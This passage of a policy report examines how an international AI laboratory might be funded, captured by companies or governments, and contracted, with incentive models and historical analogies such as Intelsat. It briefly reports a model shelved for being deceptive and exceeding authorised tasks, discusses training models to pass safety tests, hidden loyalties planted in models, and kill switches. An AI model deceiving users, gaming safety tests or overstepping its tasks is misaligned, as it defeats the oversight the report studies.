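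| Final value of the laboratory | Governments' share | Governments' return | Companies' share | Companies' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 billion | €5.25 billion | +50% | €9.75 billion | +50% |
| €10 billion | €3.5 billion | 0% | €6.5 billion | 0% |
| €7 billion | €0.5 billion | −86% | €6.5 billion | 0% |
| €5 billion | €0 | −100% | €5 billion | −23% |

If final values of €15 billion and €7 billion are equally likely, the laboratory gains 10% on average, but the companies gain 25% and the governments lose 18%. For both sides to earn 10%, the governments would need to receive 74% of any gain instead of 35%.

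The split of votes matters just as much. If votes are proportional to investment, the companies have 65% of them and can overrule the governments. The investors might have to choose between a cautious plan that is certain to leave the laboratory worth €10.5 billion and a gamble with an even chance of €15 billion or €5 billion. The gamble is worth less on average, at €10 billion. But the companies' average share would be €7.4 billion from the gamble and only €6.8 billion from the cautious plan, so they would vote to gamble. The governments' average share would fall from €3.7 billion to €2.6 billion.

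A board made up only of governments would prevent this, but the companies would then have €6.5 billion at stake and no vote. The non-voting shares in Intelsat for AGI have the same drawback for investors. As a compromise, companies could vote on purely financial matters, such as issuing new shares, while governments alone decided what to train and when to release it. The founding agreement should explicitly allow governments to delay a model even when this costs investors money. Companies would then probably pay less for their shares, and governments would have to make up the difference.

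## Could companies capture the laboratory or turn it towards profit?

Investors with votes could push the laboratory to take risks that its member governments would refuse. Even without votes or shares, a company could influence the laboratory through the information it holds, the people it hires, the models it supplies or its contacts in its home government.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry pressure and harms the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades the laboratory to correct a faulty safety test has influenced it without capturing it. The definition is harder to apply when people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

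### How companies could gain influence

The laboratory would rely on companies for information whenever it had to judge something it had not built. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and officials, and concentrated resources. AI has all three. A laboratory that trained its own models would narrow the knowledge gap, giving it an advantage over an ordinary regulator, but one that only studied models supplied by companies would narrow it much less.

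Companies could exploit the gap by flooding the laboratory with technical material or by withholding it. Withholding seems to be the greater danger. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little sign that companies use these comments alone to overwhelm officials with information. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many.

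But a company that cites few sources may still know a great deal that it keeps private. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts mentioned companies withholding information or releasing it selectively. Only one expert mentioned information overload. A contractor could do the same to the laboratory by reporting only the safety tests that went well.

People who move between a company and the laboratory bring skills the laboratory needs, but they may favour a past or future employer. If the laboratory paid a contract manager $200,000 a year and the contractor could offer $2 million a year, the manager would have a reason to stay on good terms with the contractor even if it never mentioned a job.

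Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry in a sample of 100 news articles. In four of these cases, officials kept a stake in a company while in office. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* reports a similar dispute in the EU. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, has opened an inquiry into the appointment of Siemens' chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as special envoy for industrial AI. A campaigner quoted in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* objects that Snabe also owns shares in AI companies.

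Companies can collectively influence a committee even when no single company has many seats. The EU has asked two private bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an approved standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said online that they belonged to the committee responsible. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, and people who advertise their membership may not be typical of the committee. However, the European Commission also acknowledges that industry has a majority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that academics and civil society groups may take part but often lack the money or don't know that they can.

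The committee's members join through national standards bodies, so a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who made very similar arguments and turned out to have the same manager. An international laboratory could have the same problem if several governments drew their technical advisers from the same few companies.

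A company that supplies something essential can ask for favours as well as money. The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary and would achieve little unless the companies signed it, so the EU had little power to refuse them favours while drafting it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), written with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge of drafting, while about 350 other organisations mostly had to submit written questions before crowded meetings.

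Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that developers should not have to test for large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third draft of the AI Code of Practice made this testing optional. Lobbying may not have caused the change, since the Commission already wanted lighter rules. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Even after these concessions, Meta refused to sign. A laboratory that depended on one supplier could likewise make concessions and still lose the supplier's cooperation.

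Companies can still influence the laboratory through their home government, as in the American letter. A company that wants a longer contract or a permit for a training run can ask its government to vote for it. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could apparently decide both questions alone, so an American company would have to persuade only one government. COMSAT had even more direct influence, since it managed Intelsat and also cast America's votes.

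Companies already have good access to officials. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

### Which routes each arrangement leaves open

| Arrangement | Company information | Staff movement | Seats and votes | Dependence on a supplier | Home government |
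|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Mostly closed | Open, but narrower under a ban | Closed | Closed for models, open for chips | Open |
| Absorption | Closed after a full merger | Former employees may keep old loyalties and shares | Open if former owners keep voting stakes | Closed for models after a full merger | Open |
| Contracting | Open | Open | Closed if companies have no votes | Wide open | Open |
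| Model supply | Wide open | Open | Usually closed | Open, less so with several suppliers | Open |
| Co-investment | Open if investors also do the work | Open | Open unless shares carry no votes | Open if investors also supply models or compute | Open |

Excluding companies from the laboratory closes the most routes to capture, but companies could still influence their own governments. If a ban stopped them from training frontier models, they would probably use that influence more, because they would have a strong reason to seek an exemption. They could lobby ministers, fund election campaigns and promise jobs without contacting the laboratory. Even without a ban, companies might ask their governments to cut the budget of a public competitor.

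Buying an AI company would bring its influence inside the laboratory. If the laboratory bought Anthropic, for example, Anthropic's managers would presumably run large parts of the laboratory, and they would bring their existing views on how fast to build AI. This would not be capture if the laboratory's members shared those views. The risk would be greater if former Anthropic employees still held shares in a company that sold the laboratory's models.

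Model supply keeps companies off the board but leaves the laboratory dependent on them for knowledge of the models. Contracting lets the laboratory inspect more, because it owns the finished model, but a single contractor would be harder to replace than one of several model suppliers. Co-investment can avoid the main drawbacks of both arrangements if the investors are pension funds or drug companies that have no part in building the model.

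Groups other than AI companies might also want to control the laboratory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies will put pressure on a central AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes. These groups could also urge a laboratory not to release a useful medical or legal model, even if frontier companies were kept out of it.

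### How much capture is there already?

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The researchers held 17 interviews and did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting as a means of influence, in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

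These interviews took place when hardly any binding rules for general-purpose AI existed, so the experts had little enforcement to judge. None of them thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies, but few such bodies existed then. Companies could try to shape the structure of a new laboratory.

Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 ways companies might capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 articles. But 25 of the articles came from a pool the researchers had collected themselves, and those produced very different results from the 75 they sampled from Reuters.

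| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reported lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Share that reported staff moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of how common they are, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their categories also leave much to judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and no methods in common for 35. The list also includes public complaints about unfair rules, which may sometimes be justified.

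No international AI laboratory exists, so nobody has studied capture in one. The European cases are the nearest substitute. They are good evidence that companies get more access than other groups when a public body needs their expertise or consent, but weaker evidence that this access changed the outcome.

### Why pay can draw work away from safety

A contractor could neglect safety without lobbying anyone, simply by doing what its contract rewards. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in 1991 with what they called a multitask model. An employer wants two kinds of work but can measure only one of them well. In its simplest form, pay is

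*pay = fixed fee + a × (result of task 1) + b × (result of task 2)*

where *a* and *b* are the bonuses for each unit of result. Suppose an hour of work costs the worker the same effort in either task and produces one unit of result. If *a* is larger than *b*, the worker will spend every hour on task 1. If the employer cannot measure task 2, *b* is in effect zero, so any bonus for task 1 draws effort away from task 2. The employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, as long as the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

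An AI laboratory's results are easy to measure when they concern a model's capability or delivery date. Safety is much harder to measure, because a dangerous failure may be very rare or appear only when the model is not being tested.

Public projects have this problem too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's contract with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, offered up to 14% of its value for low cost and on-time delivery but at most 1% for safety. In January 1986 the company's engineers advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and a booster seal failed soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. NASA was not trying to make a profit, but it had promised a demanding schedule of flights.

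### A worked example

Suppose a contractor assigns 100 engineers to the laboratory's model, *c* to work on capability and *s* on safety. The model scores 10√*c* on capability and 10√*s* on safety, so each extra engineer on either task adds less than the one before.

Each capability point is worth $30 million to the members. An accident would cost them $40 billion. With no safety work its probability is 10%, and each safety point reduces this by 0.1 percentage points, which makes a safety point worth $40 million. The members would like the contractor to maximise

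*30 × 10√c + 40 × 10√s*

The best division is in the ratio 30² to 40², or 36 engineers on capability and 64 on safety.

Now suppose the contract pays $3 million for each capability point and nothing for safety. The contractor puts all 100 engineers on capability and earns $300 million. The members get a model worth $3 billion but face an expected accident cost of $4 billion. The table compares this contract with several others. Its last column gives the value of the model minus the expected cost of an accident, excluding any payment to or from the contractor.

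| Contract | Engineers on capability | Engineers on safety | Chance of accident | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bonus only | 100 | 0 | 10% | −$1,000 million |
| Flat fee, full team | 36 | 64 | 2% | +$1,000 million |
| Flat fee, half the team | 18 | 32 | 4.3% | −$464 million |
| Bonus, and contractor pays 10% of accident costs | 36 | 64 | 2% | +$1,000 million |
| Same, with liability capped at $1 billion | 90 | 10 | 6.8% | +$111 million |
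| Bonus only if the model passes safety tests | 36 | 64 | 2% | +$1,000 million |
| Same, but half the safety team only learns to pass the tests | 36 | 64 | 4.3% | +$63 million |

A contractor paid a flat fee loses nothing by dividing its engineers as the members ask. But it could also send fewer engineers for the same fee and put the rest to work on its own products. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests restricting outside work when bonuses are weak. Flat fees would therefore be better suited to a subsidiary that worked only for the laboratory than to a company that also sold its own models.

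Shared liability gives the contractor a direct interest in safety. If it must pay $4 billion after an accident, each safety point saves it $4 million on average, more than the $3 million it earns from a capability point, so it chooses the same division as the members. Its expected earnings fall to $100 million, so it would probably also ask for a fixed fee of about $200 million, which would not change its choice.

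But the contractor would ask for a limit on its liability, and with a $1 billion limit it would move most of the engineers back to capability work. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Anthropic could afford a $4 billion claim, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Paying the contractor for passing independent tests avoids waiting for an accident. In the example, the laboratory withholds the whole bonus unless the model scores at least 80 for safety, a score that takes 64 engineers to reach. But the contractor then has a reason to train the model to pass the tests instead of making it safer. The laboratory could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

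Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing work between people according to how easily the employer can measure it. The laboratory could pay one company for capability and employ a separate safety team on fixed salaries, with the authority to delay delivery. The safety team would then not lose money by finding a problem. The division could never be complete, though, because the builders' choices during training affect how safe a model is.

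### How companies behave when safety costs money

The model assumes that companies respond to financial rewards, but they may also care about safety for its own sake or for their reputation. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

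This is evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a release while its competitors were selling new models. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that put other people at risk.

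In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

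Anthropic's willingness to let an outside group review its claims counts in its favour. Commercial pressure may not be the reason its evidence of safety was inadequate, since nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out misalignment in very capable models, and a public laboratory might have written an equally weak report. But Anthropic kept releasing new models while this evidence was incomplete, as the multitask model would predict for a company that earns money from capability.

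These cases suggest that a company will sometimes accept a delay when its own tests find a clear fault, but is less likely to stop because it lacks proof of safety. The laboratory's contract should make it easier to delay a faulty model, and require the company to show that a model is safe before delivering it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder if OpenAI had stood to earn a $100 million bonus for delivering it by the end of October. Instead of offering such a bonus, a contract could cover the company's costs during any delay that independent testers thought justified.

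### Capture by a member state or the laboratory's own staff

Even a laboratory without companies could serve a narrow interest, because its strongest member country might use it for military or commercial purposes, especially if that country hosted the data centres. Forethought expects a coalition to be safer than a single democracy because each member will demand protection from the others. Its plan would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. Members would also agree on rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

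Forethought does not say whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. Suppose each of the nine leaders had a 2% chance a year of using it by mistake or to force a concession, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year. If any two leaders had to act together, that chance would fall to about 1.3%, and the other eight could still stop a host government that seized the data centres. But a kill switch could not recover weights that the host had already copied, so the members would also need to keep the weights encrypted and divided among themselves.

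The rule against loyalty to one country would be harder to enforce. A member that controlled part of the training could try to hide such a loyalty in the model. The other members would have little chance of finding it unless their own experts had full access to the training data.

Companies can occasionally resist a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, whereas a national agency would normally have to follow orders. But Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order to cut off foreign users. A contractor's refusal might delay a powerful member state, but the laboratory could not rely on such refusals for protection.

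The laboratory's own staff might be harder to supervise than a contractor. Ministers on the board would meet a few times a year and would know only what the director told them. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials can use what they know, and politicians don't, to obtain larger budgets than politicians would otherwise approve. Researchers might also threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, or exaggerate the danger from rivals to avoid a pause. If a ban had closed every other frontier project, few outside experts would be left to contradict them.

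### Which safeguards would help?

The laboratory would gain most from enough technical staff to check what companies and its own managers told it. The European Commission tries to do this kind of checking on AI standards. Seven of its officials observe the drafting committee without votes, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can also refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

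This is a useful check, but it comes after people from industry have done most of the drafting. The Commission also told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it held no documents showing which organisations the committee's experts worked for. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained in July, and the European Ombudsman responded with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter with detailed questions about the committee's membership. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026, according to the case record for the reply from the European Commission (2026). A process can therefore meet the legal requirements and still leave the public unable to tell whose interests the drafters represent.

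An international laboratory could easily publish its advisers' employers, clients and shareholdings, and should do the same for outside consultants. In June 2025 Euronews reported a complaint that consultancies helping the European Commission with its AI Code of Practice had conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that one of them, Wavestone, was also helping Microsoft to promote its AI assistant. Such ties do not prove bias, but the laboratory's members would need to know about them to take them into account.

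Limits on changing jobs would be more expensive, though still affordable. If the laboratory paid departing officials $200,000 a year to wait two years before joining a supplier, and 50 people left each year, it would eventually spend $20 million a year. That is less than 2% of the cost that Abecassis and colleagues project for one leading training run in 2026. California generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so the laboratory might have to keep these people on its payroll during the wait. The rule should cover officials who choose contractors or judge safety tests. If it covered every engineer, the laboratory would struggle to recruit.

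Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for AI research and better access to policymaking for civil society. The laboratory could reserve some of its compute for outside researchers and let them publish unfavourable results without its permission. This would help prevent capture by companies, governments or the laboratory's own managers, since none of them would control all the evidence.

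Voting rules offer some protection against a company that has won over its home government. Requiring a two-thirds majority makes it harder for one country to get a dangerous model approved, but easier for one country to block a new safety rule. The laboratory could avoid this by requiring a large majority to release a model and only a minority, perhaps a third of the founding members, to delay it. A company would then have to persuade many governments to get a model released. Competitors might, for commercial reasons, persuade a few governments to delay it, so each delay should expire after a few months unless independent testers find a reason to extend it.

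## Would companies cooperate with the laboratory or lobby against it?

Frontier companies would probably help a laboratory that bought their products and lobby against one that threatened to replace them. Each company would weigh what it could gain by joining against what governments might do to it if it stayed out.

### When joining pays

Let *J* be the value of joining to a company's owners, including any payment, share of revenue and right to sell the joint model. If the company stays out, governments could leave it alone, ban its frontier training, regulate it strictly, or nationalise it and pay compensation. Call its value in those four cases *F*, *B*, *R* and *N*, and let *b*, *r* and *n* be the chances of a ban, regulation and nationalisation. The company gains by joining if

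*J ≥ (1 − b − r − n)F + bB + rR + nN*

Suppose a company would be worth $1,000 billion if governments left it alone, and the laboratory's offer is worth $600 billion to it. These figures and the others below are invented.

| What happens outside | Company's value | Chance if a ban is unlikely | Chance if the threat is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | $1,000 billion | 70% | 25% |
| Ban on frontier training | $200 billion | 5% | 50% |
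| Strict regulation | $700 billion | 20% | 20% |
| Nationalisation with compensation | $800 billion | 5% | 5% |
| **Expected value** | | **$890 billion** | **$530 billion** |

The company refuses when a ban is unlikely and accepts when the threat of one is credible. If the other two risks stay the same, it switches to accepting when the chance of a ban reaches about 41%.

Threatening regulation would not persuade the company to join in this case. Even if strict regulation were certain, the company would be worth $700 billion if it stayed out, which is more than the laboratory is offering.

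The company could also lobby against a ban. Each percentage point this takes off the chance of a ban is worth $8 billion to the company. If lobbying cut the chance from 50% to 30%, the company's expected value outside the laboratory would rise to $690 billion, and it would stay out. The threat of a ban therefore works only if a ban remains likely enough after the company has lobbied against it.

Governments could also make staying outside the laboratory less attractive without a ban. Bostrom describes how they might help one AGI company with subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers while restricting its rivals' access to advanced chips. The favoured company could then buy its rivals. Governments could give an international laboratory the same help. If this halved all four values in the table, a company would expect only $445 billion from staying outside, so it would join even though a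 ban was unlikely. But it would have strong reason to oppose such a policy before it took effect.

### Brundage's reasons for companies to join

Brundage is more hopeful about persuading companies. He came to think that the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI" was the lack of a detailed plan that suited companies and countries. He had earlier told a student that the idea was controversial because it could go against some parties' interests, but he later decided that answer was wrong. He gives four reasons why companies might agree.

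Companies might join the laboratory to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence, which governments may do if AI advances faster than safety and security. Members could use public investment and each other's experience to prevent this. The argument is sound if the alternative to joining is that bad, but ordinary regulation does not seem to be. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Trump administration already operates something close to a licensing system for advanced models. Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November.

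**New revenue.** Brundage's main example is Nvidia, which might sell the project chips that export controls would otherwise block. Recent events make this benefit more plausible. In early December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. If Congress tightens export controls in response, a buyer approved by several governments would be worth more to Nvidia. Energy suppliers and builders of secure data centres could profit too. A frontier company would have to weigh any new revenue against the sales it lost by giving up its own leading model.

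A company at the centre of the project could become an "international champion" with more prestige and resources. This might attract one or two companies, but most of the others would have to accept a supporting role.

Companies have sometimes put commercial interests aside during wars and pandemics, and Brundage thinks many people in the industry will see a joint project as their duty. He also admits that some versions of the plan could make AI companies' share prices collapse. Company leaders have said a lot publicly about how far they would cooperate.

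### What company leaders have said

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, suggested two ways for leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability. They also thought the world would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

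Altman continued to promote the inspectorate. In early 2024 he urged states such as the United Arab Emirates to convene a summit on an "IAEA for AI", according to Guerreschi, who prefers a joint laboratory.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been the clearest supporter of a joint laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed. He said he thought so, and that he sometimes talked about an "international CERN equivalent for AI", where the world's best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and a fair objection from the journalist Robert Wright, that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause because nobody expected the other companies to agree.

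Hassabis doubted that governments would cooperate, calling international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". He had expressed similar doubts a year earlier in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), saying that AI rules had to be international but that there seemed to be less cooperation than before.

Hassabis's detailed proposal of July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, was much more modest. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Companies would probably provide most of the money. At first they would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, but it would not build models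 itself.

Other companies seem to find Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog acceptable. He said their leaders agreed with him "at a high level", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, Fortune (2026) reported that the idea had gained significant support. By August, Hassabis had stepped back from running Google DeepMind day to day and was using the time to promote independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026), so his liking for a CERN-like project is weak evidence of what Google would do.

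| Date | Who | What they supported | Type of body or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | A government project as one option | Joint laboratory |
| May 2023 | The same three | An IAEA for superintelligence | Inspectorate |
| Early 2024 | Altman | A summit to create an "IAEA for AI" | Inspectorate |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | A CERN for the last steps to AGI | Joint laboratory |
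| January 2026 | Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Cooperation on safety standards | Shared rules |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | A US-led governance body that includes China | Oversight |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | A standards body like FINRA | Testing and oversight |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Shared standards and limits on superintelligence | Shared rules |

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports the joint statement by Hassabis and Amodei, and The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports OpenAI's position in May.

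As the inequality would predict, company leaders have supported oversight more often, and in much more detail, than a joint laboratory. A 30-day review delays a company briefly, while a joint laboratory might take away its main product. Altman and Brockman's argument has also changed since 2023. In November 2026 they still wanted limits on superintelligence, but by then OpenAI was presenting competition between companies as a source of progress and choice.

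### What the industry spent on elections

Several of the industry's leading figures have spent heavily to prevent regulation. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it began with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

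The donors wanted one federal law to override the states' AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry-backed groups also aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules.

But the industry was divided. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) had described the campaign spending as a reflection of the industry's political divisions.

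Leading the Future's side ended up spending less than its opponents. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by 6 November, according to Gage's figures. Groups opposed to stricter rules spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favoured safety rules or campaigned against the industry spent the other $44.4 million. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

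Leading the Future lost the only competitive election it entered, in South Carolina (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). We can infer fairly little from these defeats about the power of AI money, because Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere.

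Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion, because voters were deciding that question alone. Gage counts 41 such measures in ten states, and 40 went against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

Voters' opposition to private data centres could make the laboratory more attractive to companies, if governments could offer them sites and power that they could no longer get for themselves. But those voters might reject a public data centre too.

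Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition to regulation, partly because they need to get along with the new Congress. They may well change their tone, but they still have strong reasons to lobby. In the worked example, the whole $27.9 million would pay for itself if it reduced one company's chance of a ban by 0.0035 percentage points. Direct lobbying is also cheap for them, with OpenAI and Anthropic each reporting roughly $3 million in federal lobbying spending in 2025.

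### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Leading the Future's main aim was to override stronger state laws, and none of the bills would do that.

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
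| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and hold developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, though most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

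The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act appeared only in the first week of December, so the best evidence of companies' positions comes from earlier proposals. In June, industry groups opposed the draft Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER developed, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Labour and civil society groups opposed it too. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, later praised the bipartisan version of FRONTIER. Even so, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, although 11 had passed committee.

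In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had written. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic had thus funded candidates who supported regulation while offering lawmakers a milder version of it. This suggests that even a company sympathetic to the laboratory's aims would bargain hard over its terms.

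All this is only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to a laboratory. A company that dislikes safety rules might be glad to sell to a public project. Another might accept strict rules because they would also bind its rivals, but object to a taxpayer-funded competitor.

### How companies have treated public programmes

Companies have helped public computing programmes that did not compete with them. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power, data and models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed.

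AI companies have also welcomed the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These programmes bring the companies users and goodwill. An international laboratory that did safety research on models the companies supplied could expect a similar welcome.

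American broadband companies have lobbied against public rivals. Wilson, North Carolina, opened its own fibre network in 2008 after private providers declined to build one. Time Warner Cable, the local cable company, lobbied the state to restrict such networks, and in 2011 North Carolina passed a law that made it much harder for other cities to follow. Many other states have similar laws. A public AI laboratory that sold its models to businesses would threaten incumbents in the same way, although a company would have to lobby several governments to stop it.

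### AT&T and the satellite system

In 1960 AT&T asked for permission to launch communications satellites at its own expense. It built a satellite called Telstar and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962.

The US government did not want AT&T to own the system. According to Forethought, officials expected the company to build a monopoly that served only developed countries, whereas the government wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War. The armed forces also preferred a higher orbit that would work with simple, portable ground stations. NASA paid two of AT&T's competitors, RCA and Hughes, to develop other satellites.

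Officials then argued over who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership to help it negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating COMSAT. AT&T bought about 29% of its shares and became the largest shareholder.

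AT&T therefore gave up a system of its own in return for a large stake in the official one. In terms of the inequality, staying outside had little value for AT&T because it needed the government's rockets and a licence, and the offer to join was generous. Governments could try the same combination with AI companies. But the system was a sideline for AT&T, which kept its telephone business, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies can train them without government equipment.

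### PanAmSat's challenge to Intelsat

PanAmSat was an American company founded in 1984 to compete with Intelsat in selling international satellite services. The Intelsat treaty required members to consult Intelsat before using a separate system, so that Intelsat could judge whether that system would cause it significant economic harm. Many of the national telephone monopolies that PanAmSat needed as partners were also investors in Intelsat.

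PanAmSat concentrated on the US government, which decided in 1984 that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest. At first, American regulators barred these systems from connecting to the public telephone network, to protect Intelsat's main business. PanAmSat found a foreign partner in Peru and launched its first satellite in 1988. It ran scathing advertisements against Intelsat and sued COMSAT for breaking competition law. The lawsuit failed, largely because the courts held that COMSAT was immune when acting as America's representative in Intelsat.

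PanAmSat succeeded commercially. Its network covered most of the world by the mid-1990s, while governments gradually removed the restrictions on Intelsat's competitors. Intelsat, by then a private company, bought PanAmSat in 2006 for about $3.2 billion.

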